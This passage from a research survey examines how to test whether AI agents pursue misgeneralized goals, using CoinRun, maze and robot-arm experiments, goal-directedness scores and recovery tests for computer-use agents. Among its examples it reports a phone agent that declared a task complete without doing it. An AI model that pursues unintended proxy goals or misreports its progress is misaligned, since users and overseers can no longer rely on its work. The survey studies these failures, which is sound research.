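Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a requirement that excludes this case. The system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, while its behaviour there fits some other goal. Otherwise they count it as a capability failure. Their definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning and doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

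Under one provisional definition, a system is capable of a task if light tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, makes it good at the task much faster than learning from scratch would. To test the coin agent this way, a tester could copy the policy, train the copy briefly on levels with coins on ledges, and give an untrained network the same training. If the copy soon collects the coins and the new network doesn't, the copy probably already had the necessary skills. The original policy stays frozen, and its behaviour still needs explaining.

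There is no agreed threshold for "quickly", and a long enough tuning run will teach the skill it was supposed to reveal. Tuning can also correct a mistaken belief. If the original agent wanted coins but didn't recognize one away from a wall, a few examples might fix that, and the copy would improve just as fast as if its goal had changed. Fast progress under light tuning is therefore decent evidence against a missing skill, but it can't distinguish a wrong goal from a failure of recognition.

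One experiment by Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It did far worse than an incompetent agent moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

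Sometimes the skill is visible without any tuning. Shah and colleagues also gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and, once told that 6 was 6, answered 8. It could evidently do the sum, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

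### Scoring behaviour at every level of competence

An agent may pursue a goal but be bad at it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that allows for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better than random guessing one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function $U$.

To get predictions from that supposition, they consider every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains exactly that much, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. Call the resulting set $\Pi_U$. The score uses whichever member predicts the agent best. If the agent chooses among $k$ actions at each step, it is

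$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{k}\right)\right].$$

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares and can tell which one has cheese. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is a policy that does the same, with an average log-probability of $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$. Random guessing gives $-0.69$, so the score is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

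| Heads for the cheese | Expected utility | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that does poorly because it moves at random scores 0, while one that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and they note that worse-than-random performance could be given a minus sign. It helps testers to keep track of the sign, because a large negative score shows that the agent can tell the outcomes apart and reliably ends up with the wrong one, as the sphere-visiting agent did.

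The score also handles the case of the moved coin. Suppose a mouse was trained with the cheese always on the right and now goes right every time. On the training layout, "get the cheese" and "be on the right" both score 0.69. If the tester then puts the cheese on a random side, "be on the right" still scores 0.69, but "get the cheese" drops to 0, because assuming the mouse is seeking cheese, at any level of competence, predicts its moves no better than a coin flip. But a mouse that only had a habit of turning right would get the same scores. To tell the two apart, the tester has to make reaching the right-hand square require some other movement, as the ice did in the mouse example from Kenton and colleagues.

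When MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the score fell towards zero as the agents' actions became more random. It also fell for perfectly competent agents when the target was enlarged from one square to four, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. A tester should therefore put the candidate goals where an agent is unlikely to arrive by accident. Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, since the maximum grows with the number of decisions. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early choice sends them into different parts of the environment.

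### Measuring the skills separately

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's skills first and then ask how fully it uses them. Their score for goal-directedness on a task is

$$\text{GD}=\frac{G_{\text{actual}}-G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{full}}-G_{\text{random}}},$$

where $G_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average total reward, $G_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random actions, and $G_{\text{full}}$ is the best average that any policy with the agent's skills could achieve. If random play builds towers of 15 cm on average, full use of a model's skills would give 18 cm, and the model manages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.5. A model with poor skills can still score 1 by making full use of them.

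The denominator comes from separate tests of each skill. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10%. The researchers first had it estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 rounds, adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. Three further tasks asked the model to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random slips and distractions, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In March and April 2025, they ran eight models thirty times on each task and sub-task with three, four and five blocks.

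Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and then didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and calls the test mostly saturated. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

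Models may also do worse on long tasks simply because the conversations are long. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same sub-tasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the work themselves, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, struggled with longer conversations. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance on the first task, but not to the level its skills allowed.

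The method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into sub-tasks, and it assumes that the model knows how to combine them. On three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first idea for a configuration might not be the best. A low score can show that ability wasn't the limit, but finding out what the agent was pursuing instead takes another test. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring.

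Arghal and colleagues controlled for ability with comparison tests of equal difficulty. They rotated, reflected and transposed the grids their language model had to cross, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on its performance, so unfamiliar layout alone is a poor explanation for its errors elsewhere. The model's inaccurate internal map may explain more of them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the researchers decoded, although some of these must have matched by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good.

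### Does the goal depend on who is looking?

All these methods need an observer to choose which goals to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness therefore can't be measured objectively. A mouse that goes for cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to tell which version is right. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone chose for it.

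In an example from Orseau and colleagues, an object set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer's model allowed agents to change goals, the agent explanation beat the device explanation by 30.3 to 64.5 (lower is better). When the model didn't allow it, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and lost. The movements were identical, so the different results came from the observer's assumptions. A longer trajectory gradually corrects bad prior weights on the explanations the observer considers, but it can't add one the observer left out.

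This problem is worse with language models. People can guess what most animals want, so they can work out what an animal believes from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, which leaves far too many combinations that fit its actions.

Some of the counterexamples are less damaging. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a grid with no cheese, where wandering gets a mouse as much cheese as any other behavior would. Every mouse there gets a maximum entropy score of 0, the highest available in that grid. This result makes sense if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because a mouse's behavior in a grid without cheese can't show whether it wants cheese, just as an agent's behavior in a level without a coin can't show whether it wants coins.

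Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people keep the assumptions in view. A stronger reply is that observers choose the hypotheses but not the results. Suppose one tester thinks the coin agent's goal is to go right and another thinks it is to get far away from its starting point. Ordinary levels won't settle the disagreement. But if they start the agent at the right-hand end, the first tester predicts that it will stay there and the second that it will run left, so one of them will be wrong. Many questions about exactly how to describe a goal can be tested this way.

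The reply doesn't cover descriptions that make the same predictions in every test anyone could run, as some do for the agent that may or may not like windy days. The list of candidate goals also needs limits, because a sufficiently elaborate goal fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is perfectly directed at producing its own actions, and they avoid this problem by scoring goals over outcomes instead. I think the objection succeeds against claims to have found an agent's one true goal, but a tester rarely needs to claim that.

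### What to look for in a test

In most of these methods, the tester first looks for preserved skill, which is best done in parts of the task that almost any goal would require. A coin agent that still jumps over pits and avoids enemies has kept its competence, whatever it does about the coin. If the intended goal needs an additional skill, such as a higher jump, the tester has to check that skill separately.

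The next sign of a wrong goal is a consistent endpoint, but this is weak evidence unless the agent reaches it from different starts and by different routes. A broken agent can also end up in one place, as the sphere-visiting agent with the inverted view did. If the tester moved an agent away from such a spot and the agent found its way back around an obstacle, that would be much stronger evidence that the spot was its goal.

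The most informative sign of a wrong goal is that a rival goal predicts the agent's behaviour in a new test, preferably one where the intended goal predicts something else. When Langosco and colleagues let the coin agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right, which fits "go right" but not "go to the wall". A rival goal can also fail to predict behaviour. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some of their grids, and three quarters of the model's few wrong moves went towards it. If the model's goal had been to collect keys, it should have picked this one up nearly every time. It did so in 17% of runs and reached the intended goal in 98.9%, so the key was at most a distraction.

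## Changing the starting conditions

Moving an object or the agent before an episode begins can separate two features that always appeared together in training, such as the coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun. The controls, physics and enemies stay the same, so an agent that could finish the old levels should have the skills for the new ones, as long as the coin is reachable.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which layouts can separate two goals. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\tilde R$ a proxy, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. A level is non-distinguishing if

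$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Any other level is distinguishing. Suppose a mouse should find cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner of the maze. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes the level distinguishing, but not always. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner picks it up on the way.

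### Collecting the coin by accident

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels and then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so they also estimated how often a policy would hit a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained only with the coin at the wall missed it less often than such a policy would, so the coin probably influenced them somewhat, even though they generally ran past it.

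The choice of baseline matters a lot here. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels of *CoinRun*. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude script that kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, someone might conclude from the agent's score that it was pursuing the coin most of the time.

The remaining gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance with that many levels, but it isn't good evidence that the agent seeks coins. The script doesn't try to avoid monsters or lava, so the trained agent may have survived longer and bumped into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An equally skilled agent playing with an invisible coin would be a better matched control than a clumsy script.

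The agent may not have registered the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to a more expert agent whenever it was unsure what to do. Across 1,000 levels, it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

They then trained separate programs to decide when the agent should get help. One that received the raw image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. Another received only the agent's internal features, and it requested help less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It seems to have learned to request help near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The below-baseline miss rate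 that Langosco and colleagues found suggests that some agents do represent it to some degree. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, the agent didn't decide to leave the coin behind when it ran past.

### How much variety in training is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of levels, some of which had randomly placed coins. When 2% of the training levels had them, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test, and higher percentages helped further. In Shah and colleagues' replication, training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

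The threshold differs between games, so 2% is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, the mouse that had learned to go to the corner kept doing so until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to stop the mouse from chasing the dish.

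Rare counterexamples in training may not stop an agent from learning the proxy. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level falls short of the best possible return by at most 1 in each distinguishing level and by nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it could end with that policy. For example, if the cheese is out of the corner in 1% of levels, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because the policy that training finds also depends on what the network learns most easily. The test is still worth running even if a developer says the training data included a few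 moved coins.

### When the goal depends on distance

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment by training an agent, a mouse, in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was then placed at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at that corner, from 1 to 16 squares wide. Agents trained with wider regions found the cheese more often in fully random mazes, but agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

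In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with the cheese in the 5 by 5 region. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They call the point where the agent must choose between the routes the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behavior well.

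Its choices were partly predictable. A regression on three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing yes. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when:

- the cheese was further from the top right corner in a straight line
- the walk from the decision square to the cheese was longer
- the cheese was further from the decision square in a straight line

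The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is odd, because a mouse can't walk through walls. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese soon would care about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. They are less confident about this effect than about the effect of walking distance, partly because the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886). In one example, they lengthened the walk while holding the other two distances constant, and the mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese.

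This agent, unlike the one in CoinRun, clearly registers the object it sometimes ignores. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in its network that track where the cheese is. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

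A tester who tried only a few cheese positions could have concluded either that the agent pursues the cheese or that it doesn't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested 122 copies of one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square the same and moving only the cheese. Colouring each square by the return the agent earned with the cheese there gives a map of where the agent pursues the cheese. The number of such squares grew as the share of distinguishing levels in training rose.

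### Too many keys

The proxy goal can also be something useful for reaching the intended goal. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which earned it nothing extra and delayed its reward. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

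"Collect keys" predicts this behaviour well, but a more modest explanation might also account for it. No training maze had spare keys, so the agent never needed to learn when to stop collecting them. It might have valued keys only for opening chests and been unable to tell that it had enough. A useful follow-up would be a maze with keys but no chests, where an agent that has learned what keys are for has no reason to fetch one, even if it can't count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used more extreme ratios, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. Their agents still put keys first until the test-like mazes made up about 10% of training.

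### Measuring preferences among many objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended the moved-object test from one suspected proxy to a table of preferences. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, some with one target and others with two in sequence. Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps, which gives a simple check on competence.

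Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, so that

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour, although Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a smaller test. Agents with two rounds of training still favoured features of their first target, even when the second target didn't share them. A tester looking for proxy goals should therefore consider what every stage of training rewarded, not only the last. The agents all had the same kind of network and one training run each, so these particular preferences may not carry over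 to other systems.

### Controls of equal difficulty

A new layout can also be harder. Arghal and colleagues found that the language model GPT-OSS-20B chose a best move 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide, but only 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Its accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. If a tester moved the goal and happened to make the route longer, a drop in performance would be weak evidence of what the model was pursuing.

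The researchers avoid this problem when they rotate, reflect or transpose a grid, or swap its start and goal. All four changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length. The researchers compared 300 grids with their transformed versions, running the model ten times on each. For success rate and accuracy, the p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 and the measured effects were small.

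These grids are matched controls because they require the same navigation skill as the originals and don't introduce a rival goal. They show how much the model's behaviour changes when only the arrangement changes. Whether an edit is a control depends on which goals the tester is trying to tell apart, so the same edits could test the goals of a different agent. A mirrored CoinRun level, with the coin on the left, would be equally hard for a player who wants the coin, but an agent that only runs right would go the wrong way.

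The useless key, by contrast, tested for a proxy goal. Arghal and colleagues began with grids where a locked door blocked the route. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, so the agent had no reason to fetch the key unless collecting keys had become a goal in itself. The 17% pickup rate and the 75% of non-optimal moves towards the key come from the grids without a door.

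That 75% also needs a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to a given square, so perhaps half of all non-optimal moves would have gone towards the key by chance. Only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, and the key may have caused only some of those.

In a further test, the model had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Taking the key didn't lengthen the route, so even a weak preference could decide which way the model went. The researchers ran the same grid without the key as a control, and the model succeeded slightly more often there (75.5%, against 71.4% with the key). They don't report the most useful control figure, which, as in the invisible-coin baseline, is how often the model crossed the key's square when no key was there. If the model favoured that side of the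 grid anyway, the 67.3% might be only weak evidence that it preferred to take the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how to pick up keys and stressed that doors need them, even in grids with no door.

### The same test with robot arms

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. Before each episode, they swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. They recorded where the gripper first closed rather than whether the task succeeded, which separated where the arm was going from how well it could grasp.

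Five of the six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old location, where a different object now lay. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. In two of the five tasks, however, the object had been moved to a place where π0.5 had learned to reach for something else. That habit could explain 13 of the 42 reaches, leaving 29.

The swap left most of the scene and all of the instruction unchanged, so a policy could have returned to the old place in response to either one. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues kept a scene as it was and asked for a different object in it. Three policies still went to the place from the scene's original task. The other three, including π0.5 in most episodes, went to where the newly requested object had been in training.

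In π0.5, blocking the direct link from the instruction to the arm's actions, so that the instruction could affect them only through the image, raised reaches to the moved object from 29 to 64. The policy could evidently find and reach the object more often than it normally did, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain its failures.

### Unsuspected proxies and missing skills

To build a distinguishing level, the tester needs some idea of which features went together in training. Moving the coin could not distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall"; making that distinction required the permeable wall. Placing objects at random helps only with the features the tester thinks to randomize. Brown and Young could try every pair because their world had only 24 objects.

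Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a partial way around this. Their training method searches for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its return falls far short of the best achievable. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of its way, so the search can turn up such mazes without anyone naming the proxy. In the corner game, the method corrected the agents when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. But a mouse that gets lost also has high regret, so a tester who borrowed the search would still have to diagnose each failure. The search also needs a good estimate of the best return. In the keys and chests game, poor estimates made one version of the method do worse than ordinary training.

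The other difficulty is that a new start can require a skill the agent never practised. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that rearranging the objects lowered one robot policy's success rate by 21.3 points, to 67.3%, and attributes the drop to the policy's limited ability to adapt its movements to unfamiliar positions.

In a case study on goal misgeneralization, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a single fixed grid with lava in it. The agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved, which is brittleness rather than goal misgeneralization. An agent that has seen only one layout can succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves, and moving the goal then shows only that it memorized them. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues make varied training a precondition for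 a misgeneralized goal.

Some new layouts are impossible for any agent to solve. A few of the test mazes in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study were unsolvable, so they used agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels to show what score was realistic. Such an agent is a useful reference in similar tests. If it reaches the moved object and the original agent doesn't, the layout is solvable, but the original agent may lack a skill that the reference agent had the chance to learn.

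## Placing the agent in unfamiliar states partway through an episode

A mid-episode edit interrupts the agent while it is solving a problem, whereas a new layout gives it a new problem from the start. After the edit, the tester can see whether the agent resumes pursuing the same goal or was only replaying a sequence of moves.

Suppose the CoinRun agent has just jumped over a pit, and the tester puts it back on the near side. If the agent is replaying memorized moves, it will carry on as if it had crossed, and fall in. If it responds to the screen, it will jump again, but that is weak evidence of a goal, because a habit of jumping at pits would produce the same move. A better test is to put the agent somewhere its old moves won't get it back on course, such as a ledge where the only way down is to the left. If the agent goes left, climbs down and runs right again from several different ledges,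 running right looks like a goal rather than a habit. The coin and the wall should lie in different directions from the ledge, or the recovery won't show which of them the agent is after.

Failure to recover is harder to interpret, because a missing skill or a mistaken belief could also explain it.

### States the agent could reach and states it could not

Witty and colleagues gave these tests their vocabulary in 2018. They sort the states of a game by how an agent could get there. With $\alpha$ as a small probability, the on-policy states $S_{\text{on}}$ are those the trained agent encounters with probability above $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy from the start. The reachable states are those that at least one policy would encounter that often. The rest follows by subtraction:

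$$S_{\text{off}}=S_{\text{reachable}}\setminus S_{\text{on}},\qquad S_{\text{unreachable}}=S\setminus S_{\text{reachable}}.$$

One example is a small grid where every move takes the agent one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. The agent can never move straight up, so it can't reach the corner directly above its starting square. That corner is still a valid state, and an agent placed there could easily get to the goal.

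An agent may have visited off-policy states while exploring during training. In a small enough world, it could store the best move for each of them in a table and do well in all of them without generalizing. An evaluator who has no training records can therefore be sure a state is new to the agent only if it is unreachable.

Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states for their Amidar agents in three ways, taking states at nine points between 100 and 900 steps into a game:

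- **Random actions:** the agent played normally, then made 10 or 20 random moves before resuming its own policy.
- **Human starts:** four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over partway through 75 of the recorded games.
- **Agent swaps:** the agent took over from a differently trained agent in the middle of its game.

All three methods can fail to put the agent in an unfamiliar state. Random moves may end the game or leave the agent about where it was, and another player's route may overlap with the agent's own.

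To test unreachable states, the researchers built their own version of Amidar and edited the board in five ways. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of edited board to show what score was realistic on it.

| Edit to the board | Benchmark agent's reward, relative to the ordinary agent on the ordinary board |
|---|---|
| Add a line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
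| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player on a random free tile | 90% |

The 14% is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Something went wrong in that training run, so its score can't serve as an upper bound.

The researchers made all five edits before play began, so they are technically changes to the starting conditions. The study still belongs here because its classification depends on whether an agent could reach a state, not on when the tester creates it. The agent sees only the current frame and the three before it, so a few frames into play it couldn't distinguish a board edited before the game from the same board edited halfway through.

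### Reward earned and reward expected

Witty and colleagues measured two things from each state onward. Total accumulated reward is what the agent goes on to earn. Value-estimate error compares the return the agent's network predicts, $\hat v(s)$, with the return its policy actually gets, $v_\pi(s)$:

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s)=\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s).$$

The reward an agent earns from a state depends on how much reward is available there. If no player could score from a position, every agent gets zero, but an agent that predicts zero has at least evaluated the position correctly.

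Filling in segments and moving the player's start hurt the agent's performance most. In one example, filling in a single segment cut its reward by an order of magnitude. Under both changes, the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed one segment. Its network consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, while in ordinary play its errors were small and scattered around zero.

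Together, the two measurements suggest that the agent was brittle. An agent with a rival goal would have moved toward it, but this one predicted a high reward and stayed still. On the boards where it did worst, the activity in its network's last layer was far from anything the training states had produced, so the agent apparently didn't recognize those boards.

Training with 50 random actions at the start of each episode helped more than any other change tested. It nearly doubled the reward from human starts and on all five kinds of edited board. On boards with a displaced enemy, the agent performed almost as well as the benchmark agent trained on such boards. Some smaller networks also generalized better. Training until the ordinary score stopped rising made generalization slightly worse.

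Fifty random moves from the usual start can't produce an unreachable board, so training on the test boards doesn't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that random openings make a memorized route useless. The game is deterministic and otherwise always starts the same way, so without random openings such a route could earn most of the training reward. These results cover one game and a 2018 network design, so they're a poor guide to how brittle current agents are, though the methods have held up better.

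### Searching for the states that matter

Random moves often put an agent somewhere harmless. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) search for states in Super Mario Bros. where the next few moves decide whether the agent survives.

A search program plays the level first. It tries an action, continues from the result, and backs up whenever Mario dies, until it finds a sequence of actions that finishes the level. This sequence is the reference trace, and the states on it where the search backed up are its boundary states. Formally, a state is bad if every policy leads from it to an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action from it might lead to a bad state. For example, Mario is in a boundary state at the edge of a pit, because he can still jump, and in a bad state once he is falling.

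If actions have random effects, the search must repeat each one often enough to see its rarer outcomes. Seeing an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$ takes $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ repetitions, rounded up. For an outcome with a 10% chance, that is 22 repetitions at 90% confidence.

To test safety, Tappler and colleagues replay the reference trace up to a boundary state, give the agent control for 40 steps and record whether Mario dies. They run each test ten times. They deliberately leave out states where even a perfect agent would fail, and the reference trace went on to finish the level from every state they test.

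The researchers also test states slightly before and after each boundary, which revealed dangers that testing only the boundary states had missed. In another set of tests, they try every combination of a few actions just before the boundary. Failures in these tests need more careful interpretation, because the researchers discard action sequences that end the game by themselves but not those that leave Mario already falling.

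The agent with the most actions available died in about 38% of the basic tests, while one that could only run and jump to the right died in 10%. Part of that gap may come from the test, since the search used the simpler agent's controls and so put that agent in positions more like those in its training. Either way, the deaths are evidence about competence, because staying alive serves almost any goal in this game. A tester could use these results to find states where an agent still copes, then observe where it goes from there.

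To test performance, Tappler and colleagues generate a varied set of successful or partly successful traces by fuzzing, a software-testing technique that makes many random changes to an input. Starting from the reference trace, they insert, remove, change and append actions, and sometimes splice two traces together. They favour the resulting traces that earn more reward and visit new states, and keep the best trace from each of 50 generations. In the test, the agent takes over after the first 20 actions of a trace, then after 40, and so on, and the researchers compare its total reward with the reward from continuing the trace.

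This comparison partly solves the problem with raw reward, because the rest of the trace shows what was achievable from that state. Early in the traces, only the well-trained run-and-jump agent beat this standard, and no agent with a quarter as much training came close.

### Returning to a task after a mistake

Agents that operate desktop software often put themselves in unfamiliar states, because a mistake can leave a file or database in the wrong state for the rest of the task. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six such agents and traced each failure to the step that caused it. They replayed each run to that step, or up to 25 steps beyond it, and let the same agent continue without warning it about the mistake. The agent had up to 100 more steps, and they recorded whether it noticed the mistake and whether it completed the task in any of three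 attempts.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of noticing mistakes, 44.0%, five steps after the error. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate, at 25.5%. Skill at the tasks didn't guarantee recovery. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the source tasks from a clean start but noticed between 7.8% and 18.5% of its own mistakes. Noticing a mistake didn't help much. On average across the six agents, runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent recognized the problem and 12.2% when it didn't.

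Agents that didn't notice the corrupted state almost always carried on from it. An agent that took records from the wrong year and writes a report from them is probably still trying to do its task, but with a false belief about which records it has, so this is not goal misgeneralization. A tester could check whether the agent would resume the right task by telling it about the error.

Hu and colleagues also looked at what happens when the screenshot of the mistake drops out of the agent's memory, which holds the last 20 screenshots. Between 20 and 25 steps after the error, the share of mistakes GPT 5.5 noticed rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. They suggest that the damage becomes easier to see while its origin becomes harder to work out. The comparison is rough because shorter runs are lost as the number of steps after the error grows,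 and the two figures come from different sets of states.

These agents failed in states they had created themselves, so the tests concentrate on the kinds of mistakes they already tended to make. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) start from successful runs instead. They stop a run partway, let a perturbing policy take the agent off course, and test whether the agent gets back to where it was. The screen could match even if a hidden settings file had changed, so they also replay the remaining actions of the original run and check that these still complete the task.

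Agents that simply continued rarely restored the earlier state. When the researchers gave a recovery policy an image of the target state and some context about it, success rose more than tenfold. The agents evidently had an ability they weren't using. But an agent can pursue its goal without undoing anything, so for a tester interested in goals, the final outcome matters more than a return to the old path. If someone has moved a file, for example, the agent can open it in its new place, and this test would count that as a failure to recover.

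An agent sometimes drops its task without taking up another. *AndroidReality* (2026) describes a phone agent that set out to raise the screen brightness to its maximum. When a message notification appeared, the agent dismissed it, landed on the home screen, and declared the task complete without having adjusted the brightness. With an added module that compared the screen with the task, the system reopened the settings and finished. The agent in the first run may have taken the home screen as a sign that it was done, which would explain the failure without a rival goal.

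### Inheriting a transcript that has drifted

With a language model, a tester can also replace the history that led to the current state. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies this in the simulated investment fund that Menon and colleagues later reused. In the most relevant experiments, the model's lasting goal was to minimize its portfolio's carbon emissions, but its instructions told it to maximize profit until the fund reached a set size. By the time it had to switch back to the emissions goal, its transcript was full of its own profit-seeking trades.

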